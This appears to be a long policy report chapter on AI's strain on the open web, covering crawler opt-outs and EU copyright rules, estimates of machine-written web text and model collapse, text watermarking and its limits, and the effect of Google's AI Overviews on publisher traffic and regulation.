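EU copyright law gives archives and websites some legal backing. The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the copyright holder has opted out. For works published online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs.

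The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to comply. Its copyright chapter commits companies to:

- collect only lawfully accessible content, without breaking through paywalls or other technical protections, and avoid known piracy sites;
- follow robots.txt and other widely used opt-out signals when they crawl for training data;
- reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works;
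- give copyright holders a contact point for complaints.

Most of the large American developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's powers to fine developers under the AI Act were due to begin in August 2026. The Act still binds companies that did not sign, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

The code gives robots.txt some of the legal force it has always lacked, but it helps open archives less than it helps newspapers. It covers crawling for training, so a company can argue that fetchers fall outside it. The official robots.txt standard does not include a delay between requests, as Kim and colleagues point out, so a company could honour every opt-out and still overload a server. The right to opt out also belongs to the copyright holder, who is often a paper's author rather than the repository that stores it.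 If the author chose an open licence, that licence was largely meant to allow reuse.

### What the defences shut out

COAR (2025) reported that some institutions had blocked machine access to their repositories and unintentionally shut out scholarly aggregators, indexing services and directories. This is a serious loss because people find most of a repository's contents through such services, as UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* explains. Amell quotes a report that Cloudflare's blocking, a defence against AI companies, had stopped the Internet Archive from saving pages from MIT Press, a leading open-access publisher.

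Archives also withdraw features or access. The Linux administrators are switching off resource-intensive functions, at least for anonymous visitors. Dohe warns that many libraries may have to restrict open access to their collections to stay online. Institutions in Weinberg's study were reluctant to require logins, partly because they doubted logins would work for long and partly because their purpose is to make collections easy to reach. Fines Schlumberger calls such restrictions enclosure, after the fencing of common land. Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025) expresses concern that people who spent decades defending an open internet now welcome them.

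Other sites stay open to readers but bar AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) documented the first wave of these restrictions. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt rules closed off about 5 percent of the text in C4, a large public dataset of web pages, and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Longpre and colleagues argued that this could degrade open training datasets, which independent researchers also use.

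According to the review in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, later studies found that restrictions grew more slowly after the initial surge and that a small but growing number of sites now explicitly invite AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler in May 2025, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. A developer that obeys robots.txt will therefore collect a larger share of its data from unreliable sites than one that ignores it.

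Bans on named crawlers don't affect human readers, and a site can lift them quickly. It makes sense for operators to start with these bans and use stronger measures, such as logins or puzzles, only on the parts of a site that are most expensive to serve, because those measures inconvenience every visitor.

### Which remedies work against disguised crawlers

The seven conditions that explained the satellite cases give very different results for crawlers that identify themselves and those that hide. The scores use the same 0-to-2 scale.

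| Condition | Declared crawlers | Disguised crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Few, identifiable operators | 2 | 0 |
| Harm that outsiders can measure and trace | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap fix | 2 | 2 |
| Keepers with one voice | 1 | 1 |
| Usable lever | 1 | 0 |
| Operator depends on the resource | 1 | 1 |
| Rules for totals and future products | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 14 | 9 | 5 |

Declared crawlers score slightly better than Starlink dimming, mainly because their operators could use bulk copies and pause between requests without giving up anything they sell. The archives' keepers lose a point because they have only begun to coordinate. COAR has published a guide to defences, which concludes that there is no "silver bullet", according to Goldenberg-Hart's *Dealing with AI Bots*. OpenAIRE, a European open-science network, set up a working group because repositories had no shared framework. Archives still have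 no agreed limit for crawlers like the magnitude 7 brightness limit that astronomers set for satellites.

The zero for future products is because of the fetchers. Many sites had rules for crawlers that collect training data, and companies then launched fetchers, whose operators could say that those rules did not apply.

Disguised crawlers hide who operates them, which rules out most remedies. Archives and websites cannot negotiate with an unknown operator, bill it or report it to the Commission. Limiting or blocking individual addresses also fails. Researchers can sometimes trace a scraper by planting unique text and watching for an AI system to repeat it, as in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), but by then the harm has already happened.

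The remedies that still work do not require identifying a crawler's owner. The simplest is to reduce the work of serving pages by storing ready-made copies and generating fewer links automatically. An archive of musical scores, for example, does not need a separate public address for every possible combination of instruments.

A site can also limit the total computing power it uses for demanding tasks. If it limits anonymous searches to a fixed share, a swarm of crawlers can fill that share but cannot take down the rest of the site. Anonymous searches would take longer during an attack, but people reading ordinary pages would notice little.

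Wikimedia's approach of recognising welcome users also still works when crawlers disguise themselves, because a disguised crawler gets only the low anonymous limit. Known researchers, search engines and archives can get higher limits through accounts or, later, signatures. The anonymous limit could gradually fall until an open archive is open only to people with accounts, so keepers should publish the limit and review it. Proof-of-work checks still partly work, as the Linux figures show, but they seem best kept for emergencies.

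None of these measures stops the companies that sell access to home internet connections. These companies have customers, contracts and software inside other firms' apps, so they may be easier to find than the crawlers that use their services. App stores could refuse software that resells a household's connection without clear consent, and consumer regulators could investigate it. An individual library has little influence over app stores or regulators, but a group of libraries could complain together and supply their server logs as evidence.

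## Keeping machine-written text from spoiling web data

The companies that crawl the web also run the models that now write a good deal of it. That text ends up in the collections that researchers and AI developers rely on, above all Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. A linguist who uses the snapshots to study how English is changing may end up studying chatbot output, and a developer who trains a new model on them trains it partly on the output of older models.

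### How much of the web is machine-written

Recent estimates of the machine-written share of web text run from a tenth to about half, mostly because they count different pages. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the marketing firm Graphite looked only at new articles and ran 55,400 in English from Common Crawl through three detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive and tested the longest paragraph on each page.

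Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* covers 10,000 English pages, both old and new, from each of 49 snapshots. In the largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues tested 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles | March 2026 | About 50% (mainly AI-written) |
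| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Pew Research Center | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English | August 2026 | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |

Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles had hardly changed since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of all pages was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 before 2025. Both can be right, because if half of all new pages are machine-written, the share of the whole web will keep rising towards half as new pages are added.

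The two figures for all English pages are harder to reconcile, because both studies used Common Crawl and the same free detector, made by the company Pangram. Part of the difference could come from the detector's errors. It flags some human pages and misses some machine-written ones, and a simple formula corrects for both:

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

Here p is the true share of machine-written pages, f is the share of pages the detector flags, a is the share of human pages it flags by mistake, and s is the share of machine-written pages it catches. Visokay and colleagues measured a on snapshots from before 2022, when almost nobody published machine-written text. They found that a was 4.5 percent for English pages and 28.5 percent for pages that mix English with another language. They measured s on texts of known origin, and the detector caught about 72.5 percent of the machine-written English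 texts but only 36 percent of those in other languages.

If the detector flags 27 percent of English pages, the formula gives a true machine-written share of 33 percent. The answer would be 37 percent if the detector caught only 66 percent of machine-written pages, its worst result on any English collection, and 24 percent if it caught all of them. The team's own, more elaborate calculation gives a range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent for the whole web, which is probably too narrow. The study also used a second detector, but it did little better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the first. Much of the test text also came from 2023 models, and nobody knows how well the detector catches text from 2026 models.

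Detector errors still don't explain the gap with Pew. Pew's false positives were only about 1 percent, and the same correction raises its estimate from 10 percent to about 13. The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of text. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, while Pew tested the body text of whole pages, where menus and notices can keep a detector from catching a machine-written paragraph. So machine-written text makes up between an eighth and a third of English pages, and at least a third of new ones.

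Machine-written text is very unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. The machine-written share was 11.6 percent on the best-connected sites and 27.5 percent on the least-connected ones, which include small businesses and personal pages. It was only about 6 percent on American university and government sites. Common Crawl's snapshots also leave out sites that block its crawler. Reputable news sites bar AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do, so the archive may contain a larger share of machine-written text than the web that people read.

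### What the text does to the data

Three quarters of the Americans whom Dolezal and colleagues surveyed believed that AI text was making the web less accurate. The team found no significant link between the share of AI text and the rate of false statements in each month's sample, though with only 33 months of data they could have missed a small one. They also found that AI-written sites were 33 percent more similar to one another than other sites were, on the team's measure, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. A researcher tracking the mood of web writing over these years could have mistaken the spread of AI text for people growing more cheerful.

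Researchers can correct for detector errors when they estimate an average, but not when they judge a single page. Visokay and colleagues mention the Caine Prize for African Writing, whose organisers put the winning story of 2026 under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when the study appeared. Journals have the same problem with submissions.

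### Model collapse

AI developers also worry that training on machine-written text will make their models worse. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues trained a chain of language models, each on text that the previous one had produced, and found that the later models deteriorated. They called this model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the two stages they identified, in which models first lose the rare cases in the original data and later produce a narrow range of text that no longer resembles the original data.

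A very simple model that only learns an average shows why. Each generation computes the average of a batch of data, then produces a new batch scattered randomly around it, so the new batch's average is slightly off. If each generation uses only the newest batch, these errors build up, and after ten generations the expected squared error is ten times as large as after the first.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new data normally joins the old data instead of replacing it. If the simple model keeps every batch, the tenth batch is a tenth of its data, so that batch's error counts a tenth as much and its squared error a hundredth as much. The total squared error after ten generations is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55 times the first generation's, and it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's, however many generations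 follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this kind of limit for linear models and found the same pattern in experiments with language models.

Keeping the old data prevents the decline, but the new data adds almost nothing. Ten batches of human data would have cut the squared error to a tenth of its starting value, while ten batches that are mostly the model's own output leave it slightly higher than it started. This explains two seemingly contradictory findings. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data replaces real data completely, and that keeping even 1 percent real data changes that result. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The first finding concerns whether models get steadily worse, and the second whether more data still helps. *When Does Model Collapse Occur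 in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the stricter test, counting a model as collapsed if it does much worse than it would have if trained on the same amount of natural data.

These proofs concern models that learn from unchecked output. Developers also produce synthetic text deliberately and check it before training on it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which a strong labeller supplies verified answers to machine-written questions, the verified data accumulates, and every new model starts again from the same base. Checking adds information that a model's own output lacks. Dolezal and colleagues expect web contamination to affect mainly the first stage of training, which uses bulk web text. They consider it an open question whether the damage persists when the text comes from many different models.

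Web data is therefore more likely to lose value gradually, as each new snapshot adds less to what developers and researchers already have. A sudden collapse of AI models seems unlikely. Large developers can pay for checked data or new human writing, but university researchers who depend on free snapshots mostly can't.

### Marking text when a model writes it

Sorting text after publication is slow and unreliable, so it makes sense to ask AI companies to mark text as their models produce it. This is the nearest equivalent to dimming a satellite, because the company changes its product before release so that others can remove the harm. Satellites dimmed to magnitude 7 still leave trails in Rubin's images, but software can correct for the ghosts. Marking does not change the number of machine-written pages, just as dimming does not change the number of satellites.

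The usual mark for text is a statistical watermark, a pattern in the choice of words that only someone with a secret key can see. An article from the United Nations University describes the common "green list" version, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

1. Before the model picks a word, the secret key and the preceding word divide its vocabulary at random into a green list and the rest. The green list's share of the vocabulary is γ.
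2. The model slightly raises the chance of every green word. If "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, it leans towards the green one.
3. The lists change after every word, so the model doesn't favour any word throughout and readers notice nothing.
4. Someone with the key later recreates the lists for a text of T words and counts the green ones, g.
5. That person compares g with the number that chance would produce.

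Text from a writer who knows nothing of the key contains about γT green words, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The score is the number of standard deviations above chance:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 words has 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If a text has 130, z is 30/7.07, or 4.24, which fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would reach. If somebody paraphrases it and only 110 green words remain, z falls to 1.41, which about one unmarked text in twelve would reach.

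Archives need a high threshold because they test so many pages. A Common Crawl snapshot averages about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to test, and roughly 1.2 billion of those would be human-written if the 24 percent estimate is right. A threshold of 4.24 would wrongly flag fewer than 25,000 of them, but one low enough to catch the paraphrase would wrongly flag about 100 million. Longer texts are easier to detect because the score grows with the square root of the length. A paraphrase in which 55 percent of the words stayed green would reach 4.24 at about 1,800 words, far longer than most web pages.

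### Google's test of SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which the company described in *Nature* in 2024, does not favour words from any list. Anthropic uses a version of it, which it explains in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). A language model normally uses a random number to choose between suitable words. With the watermark, a key and the last few words determine that number. Each word is as likely as before, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the numbers it produces.

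Google tested whether watermarking affects quality by serving watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini model and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of other users. The test covered nearly 20 million answers and found no significant difference. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw none either. This is strong evidence that watermarking does almost no harm to the quality of an operator's answers. But the ratings don't measure how many watermarks survive after people edit the answers and post them online.

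Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark is weak in short passages, in code and in factual sentences where only one word is right. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a human text, there may be too few changes to detect. Claude's translations carry the mark even when a person wrote the original. Light editing probably leaves the mark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. Each company has its own key, so a missing Claude watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

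### Labelling laws in late 2026

Companies are marking text now mainly because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires those that supply generative AI to mark their systems' output in a form that machines can read. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty applied from 2 August 2026, with a delay until 2 December for systems already on the market. That delay has now ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

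The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission has accepted it as a way of showing compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out the parts that matter most for web text:

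- Providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that models actually choose), or about 150 words.
- They must offer a way to detect the mark, in principle free of charge. Independent researchers, media and civil society groups get unlimited access.
- By 2 February 2027 their detectors must work together, so that nobody has to query each company in turn.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for most of the company's models. Anthropic applies them worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit them to Europe. Its detector was still in private preview for eligible organisations in November. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in August that it planned to mark text but gave no date, and had reportedly built a text watermark earlier but held it back because people could get around it.

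Article 50 also requires visible labels on some published text, but only if the text concerns matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A roofing company's machine-written advice page needs no label, and the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured is mostly on small sites of that kind. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that platforms that only host other people's content generally have no labelling duty under Article 50.

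China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated text and hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and flag content that looks machine-made. But the metadata is lost when someone copies the text into a web page. California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators passed in 2024 and later postponed to August 2026, requires large providers to mark images, video and audio, but not text.

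### Models with public weights

Anyone can download a model with public weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it with their own software. InfoQ (2026) explains that the watermark works only at the sampling step, when the software picks the next word, so a user who controls the software can leave it out. The same user can also have an unmarked model paraphrase marked text from a commercial one. InfoQ reports that removal tools appeared within hours of the watermark's launch.

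The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, so developers of open-source models must mark the text their models generate, but users can undo the marking. The first draft of the EU code suggested training the mark into the model's weights, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Freshfields reports that the final code softened the model-level requirements. A mark in the weights would be harder to remove than one in the software, though further training could probably weaken it.

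A more practical step is to make watermarking the default in the programs people use to run public models, since many users never change default settings. Google has released its text watermark for use in the software of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. But the key would have to be public, so anyone could check a text for the watermark, and a forger could add it to human writing.

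Partial marking would still help a good deal. If 70 percent of machine-written pages carried a readable mark and an archive could set those pages aside, the machine-written share of the remaining pages would fall from 24 percent to about 9 percent. The real gain may be smaller, because people who publish machine-written pages in bulk for advertising money have the most reason to strip the mark.

Archives can also act without depending on operators, by preserving dated copies from before 2022, weighting their samples towards well-connected and institutional sites, and limiting the number of pages from any one site. Dolezal and colleagues suggest certifying human writing instead of machine writing, with signed records of where a text came from. But a signature only proves who vouched for a text, and a person can sign something a model wrote.

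### Scoring marked and unmarked models

The table uses the same 0-to-2 scale as before. The operators in the first column are companies that run their own models, and those in the second are people who run public models.

| Condition | Company-run models | Public-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Few, identifiable operators | 2 | 0 |
| Harm that outsiders can measure and trace | 1 | 1 |
| Cheap fix | 2 | 0 |
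| Keepers with one voice | 1 | 1 |
| Usable lever | 2 | 1 |
| Operator depends on the resource | 1 | 0 |
| Rules for totals and future products | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 14 | 10 | 3 |

Company-run models score higher than Starlink dimming because the fix doesn't make the product worse and the EU can deny a company money and customers. Article 50 also covers every new model from its first day, and no comparable rule exists for satellite brightness. Company-run models lose a point for measurement because outsiders can't yet use most of the detectors freely, and another because no rule limits the total amount of machine-written text. The keepers of web data lose a point for unity because, although experts and 187 participants agreed on a code, archives have never said what share of machine-written text they could tolerate.

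These scores suggest that most text taken directly from the large assistants will carry a mark within a year or two, while the machine-written share of the web keeps rising. The weaker column also undermines the stronger one, because anyone can remove a mark by having a public model rewrite the text.

Archives should keep marked pages and treat the mark as information about them. A marked text may be a person's own work that Claude translated, and discarding it would exclude writers who are less fluent in English. Common Crawl could publish each test result alongside the page, so that linguists could leave marked pages out and people studying AI's spread could select them. This would require testing more than a billion pages a month. The code promises independent researchers unlimited access, but PLMJ, a law firm, reads it as restricting the detection of text watermarks to specialists because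 the method is less reliable. The archives' best chance to get bulk access to the detectors is before February 2027, while the companies are still deciding how their detectors will work together.

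## Protecting search quality

Most readers find web pages through a search engine, which has to rank machine-written pages against everything else. Companies that mass-produce pages for advertising money contaminate the results. Search engines cause a separate harm by writing their own answers above the links, which diverts readers from websites. Google, which handles about 90 percent of the world's searches, is responsible for much of that diversion, though it also fights the contamination of its results.

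### Crowded results

Search results had problems before chatbots wrote much of the web. *A Longitudinal Investigation of SEO Spam in Search Engines* (Bevendorff and Wiegmann, 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews. Results were collected from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Most of the high-ranking reviews used affiliate marketing, which pays the writer a commission when a reader buys, and 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* quotes the researchers as calling significant amounts outright spam. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* is more cautious, reporting that Google's results had improved somewhat by the end of the study, though each ranking update helped only for a while. The study covers only product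 reviews, where commissions make spam unusually profitable.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what happens when machine-written pages multiply. For each of 1,000 questions, they downloaded ten pages that Google ranked highly. A cheap language model blended those pages into 20 new articles, using keywords likely to help them rank well. The team added the articles one at a time and ranked the growing pool by two methods, a standard keyword formula and a language model.

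When half the pool was machine-written, machine-written pages filled 68 percent of the top ten places under the keyword formula and 76 percent under the language model. When two thirds was machine-written, they filled about 80 percent under both. Answers written from the results stayed about 70 percent accurate, partly because the blended articles were correct more often than the originals (67 percent against 52). A user would therefore notice nothing as pages by people dropped off the first screen, even though those pages were the only source for the new articles.

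Yu and colleagues also tested articles with deliberate errors. The language model kept nearly all of them out of the top ten, but the keyword formula gave them up to 24 percent of those places. Real search engines also weigh a site's reputation. The simulation left this out, so it probably exaggerates how easily new content farms can take over search results.

The evidence from real systems is less worrying. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran about 19,000 sources cited by AI search engines through Pangram, the detector used in the studies of web text. Pangram flagged 15.2 percent as highly likely to be machine-written. That is near the low end of the estimates for English pages in general, so these search engines don't seem to favour machine-written pages much. Two thirds of the sites with a flagged source had only one in the sample, so it would be hard to fix the problem by blocking the worst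 sites.

AI answers can also be wrong when their sources are sound. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches on Google in March and April 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above the results. The cited sites were more credible, on average, than those on the first page of ordinary results. But the cited pages contradicted 4.1 percent of the overviews' claims, and the team could not find support for another 7 percent. The overviews contained about 13 claims each on average, so there was roughly one contradicted claim for every two overviews.

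Outsiders are also finding it harder to check search quality. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) notes that researchers rarely assess search engines over time or at scale. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September Google has served altered result pages to suspected rank trackers, commercial tools that run automated searches to record where sites appear. One tracker found this on 8 percent of its pages, and another company estimated 5 to 20 percent, depending on the tool. Google may have good reasons to resist automated searches, but academic studies often depend on them too.

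### Visits lost to AI answers

The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, which monitored the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked on a result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. The gap remained after the team allowed for the wording of each search and each person's habits. People clicked on a source cited in the overview only 1 percent of the time. But the researchers did not control who saw an overview, and because they collected the result pages in April, they may have misclassified some of the March searches.

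A randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, has since given stronger evidence. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some participants, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that would normally show an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, and people who couldn't made 0.61, so overviews cut these clicks by 38 percent. Overviews appeared on about 42 percent of searches, so roughly one click was lost for every ten searches.

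Participants without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen reported a 39.8 percent fall in clicks. The participants were paid volunteers using desktop computers, so the figure for phones could be quite different.

The effect on Wikipedia looks smaller. Google made overviews a default feature in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and did the same for French. By the end of 2024, search visits to the English articles had fallen by about 5 percent relative to the German and French versions, or some 100 million visits a month. Xu and colleagues cite the same researchers' earlier estimate of about 15 percent.

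The 5 percent and the 38 percent measure different things, because the Wikipedia figure averages over readers in every country and includes searches that showed no overview. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits would have fallen by 12 to 14 percent.

### What the loss does to a website

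For a site that earns its money from advertising, the share of visits it loses is roughly

L = s × q × d

where s is the share of its visits that come from search, q is the share of those searches that now show an overview, and d is the fall in clicks when they do. Suppose that a site gets 70 percent of its visits from search. With the experiment's figures, it loses 0.7 × 0.42 × 0.38, or 11 percent. A site that mainly answers questions would do worse. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 65 percent of searches phrased as questions, which would raise the loss to 17 percent.

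Writing an article costs the same however many people read it, so if the site spent 90 percent of its income on writers and servers, an 11 percent loss would wipe out its profit. It would then have to publish less, which would leave Google with less to summarise.

Some sites have lost far more. Xu and colleagues report that the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell 90 percent, and that the music site Stereogum blamed overviews for a 70 percent drop in its advertising revenue. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025 and that the company cut 21 percent of its staff. But overviews existed for only the last year of that period, so they can't explain the whole fall. A mid-2025 survey of premium publishers found a median loss of 10 percent of visits from Google in a year.

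### Google's account

Google says that overviews help publishers. As Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan summarise its argument, overviews make searching easier, so people search more and follow links to helpful pages. Google also says that the remaining clicks are of higher quality.

Earlier research gives this some support. Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News shut down in Spain, because readers had used it to find articles. Reddit may also have gained from overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments in Reddit communities after overviews launched, and Reddit is among the sites that overviews cite most often.

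The experiment contradicts Google's account on each point it tested. Participants who saw overviews did not search more, and when they clicked through to a site, they stayed no longer and were no less likely to leave immediately. Google could still be right about the long run, because two weeks is too short to show whether people slowly come to rely on it for more kinds of question. Google has far more data than any outside researcher and could publish a longer experiment of its own.

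### One company as keeper and operator

In the earlier cases, the company doing the damage was separate from the body looking after the resource. Google fills both roles in search, since it ranks the pages, sells the advertising beside them and writes the answers above them.

Google still has a reason to protect search quality, since people would leave a search engine full of spam. But its interests differ from those of the sites when an overview replaces a visit. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that overviews cited, so a lost visit usually meant lost income. Google's own advertisements stayed on the page, sometimes above the overview, and in the experiment people clicked on sponsored links as often as before. Google can therefore earn money from a search even when its overview keeps the user from visiting a publisher, whereas a satellite company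 earns nothing from the observations it spoils.

Until mid-2026, websites also had no practical way to keep their content out of Google's AI overviews. A site can block most AI crawlers and lose little, but Google uses the same crawler for ordinary search and for overviews, so a site that blocked it would disappear from most people's searches. Google announced a separate opt-out from AI answers only after Britain's competition authority had proposed to require one.

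### Google's policy against mass-produced pages

Since March 2024 Google has prohibited "scaled content abuse", meaning large numbers of pages made mainly to win rankings, whether a person or a program wrote them. The rule is sensible because it targets the harmful use, and Google does not have to prove that a model wrote a page. The penalty is also effective, because a content farm loses most of its readers when Google drops it from search results.

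Google enforces the policy partly through periodic spam updates, including one in August 2026 and another in September. Search Engine Land reported that the August update changed rankings more than usual, but that does not show that the results got better. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) compared results for the same searches in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Only about 36 percent of the pages returned for a typical search in October still appeared in March, but the average quality of the sites hardly changed during the study, despite three general updates and two spam updates. The last searches came six months after the new policy began, so it had made little visible difference by then, though an average can hide changes for particular kinds of search. The policy would also miss the blended articles in the simulation if each came from a different small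 site that published only a few.

### The UK's opt-out

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest on AI answers. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets it set rules for the company without proving that it broke the law. The rules for publishers followed on 3 June 2026. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must:

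- let any site keep its pages out of AI answers and out of the training of Google's models;
- not rank or display the site worse in ordinary results because it did so;
- credit sources clearly and accurately, with links;
- give sites data on how users respond to their content in AI answers.

Most of these duties took effect on 3 December. Google has until March 2027 to let sites withhold single pages. It first objected that this would mean constantly recrawling pages and would confuse users, but later told the CMA that it could do this in nine months. The CMA could press Google on this because it can require Google to answer its questions, which no group of publishers can do.

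*UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Google would extend its opt-out to sites outside Britain. By 31 August the opt-out was reaching all site owners, according to *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026). *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how Google also added click figures for AI features to its reports for site owners, two days before the British deadline. The British rule has therefore brought some benefit to sites in other countries too.

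Opting out may not bring back a site's visits. If one cooking site withdraws, Google can write the same overview from other sites' recipes, and the site loses its link in it. That loss is small, since citations in overviews produced only about 8 percent of clicks in the experiment, but the site gains nothing in exchange. Opting out would help a site only if so many good sites did it that Google's overviews became worse or rarer. Agarwal and Sen therefore doubt that an opt-out is enough, and suggest more prominent links or licensing payments as well. They add that licensing would probably favour large publishers.

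Publishers made the same objection to the CMA, and many asked it to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block one without the other. The CMA judged this to be about as effective as the opt-out but less proportionate. The opt-out leaves some gaps, because Google does not have to remove content that its models have already learned from and may still use pages that appear in open-source datasets. The CMA says it will watch whether publishers use the controls and win deals with Google, and will work on measures for a "fair exchange of value" if necessary.

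Two other British measures concern competition between search engines more than visits to websites. *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (Saran, 2026) reports a June requirement that Google rank ordinary results objectively and share data with other services. The CMA is still analysing responses to its proposals on users' choice of search engine. In March, KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, argued that the CMA's proposals would do little to help rival search engines.

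### The European Commission's investigations

The European Commission is investigating whether Google's use of publishers' content for AI breaks EU competition law, and has not yet reached a decision. Over the summer it asked publishers whether Google's opt-out was any use, with replies due on 28 August. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the answers may decide whether the Commission accepts the opt-out as sufficient. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the five groups added evidence at the end of October. Google launched AI Overviews in France only on 22 July 2026, so the groups can compare their traffic shortly before and after the launch. If the Commission finds an infringement, it can fine Google up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

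The Commission has already acted on related issues. In July it ordered Google to share search data and open its Android phone system to rival AI services, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). This may help Google's rivals, but many of them also write answers from other people's pages. A week later, the Commission ruled in its *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) that Google breaks the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest online platforms, by ranking its own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than others. Publishers could argue that placing an overview above their links is the same kind of favouritism. Google would probably answer that an overview is part of search, not a separate service, which is how it described its AI features to the CMA.

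In August, a French press association also asked the country's competition authority to make Google pay for overviews, after a ruling against Meta in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

### Lawsuits

The education company Chegg sued Google in an American federal court in February 2025, and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, followed in September. Both argue that Google uses its power over search to make sites supply content for the answers that replace them. Reddit shareholders have sued Reddit, claiming that it played down the effect of Google's AI overviews on its traffic.

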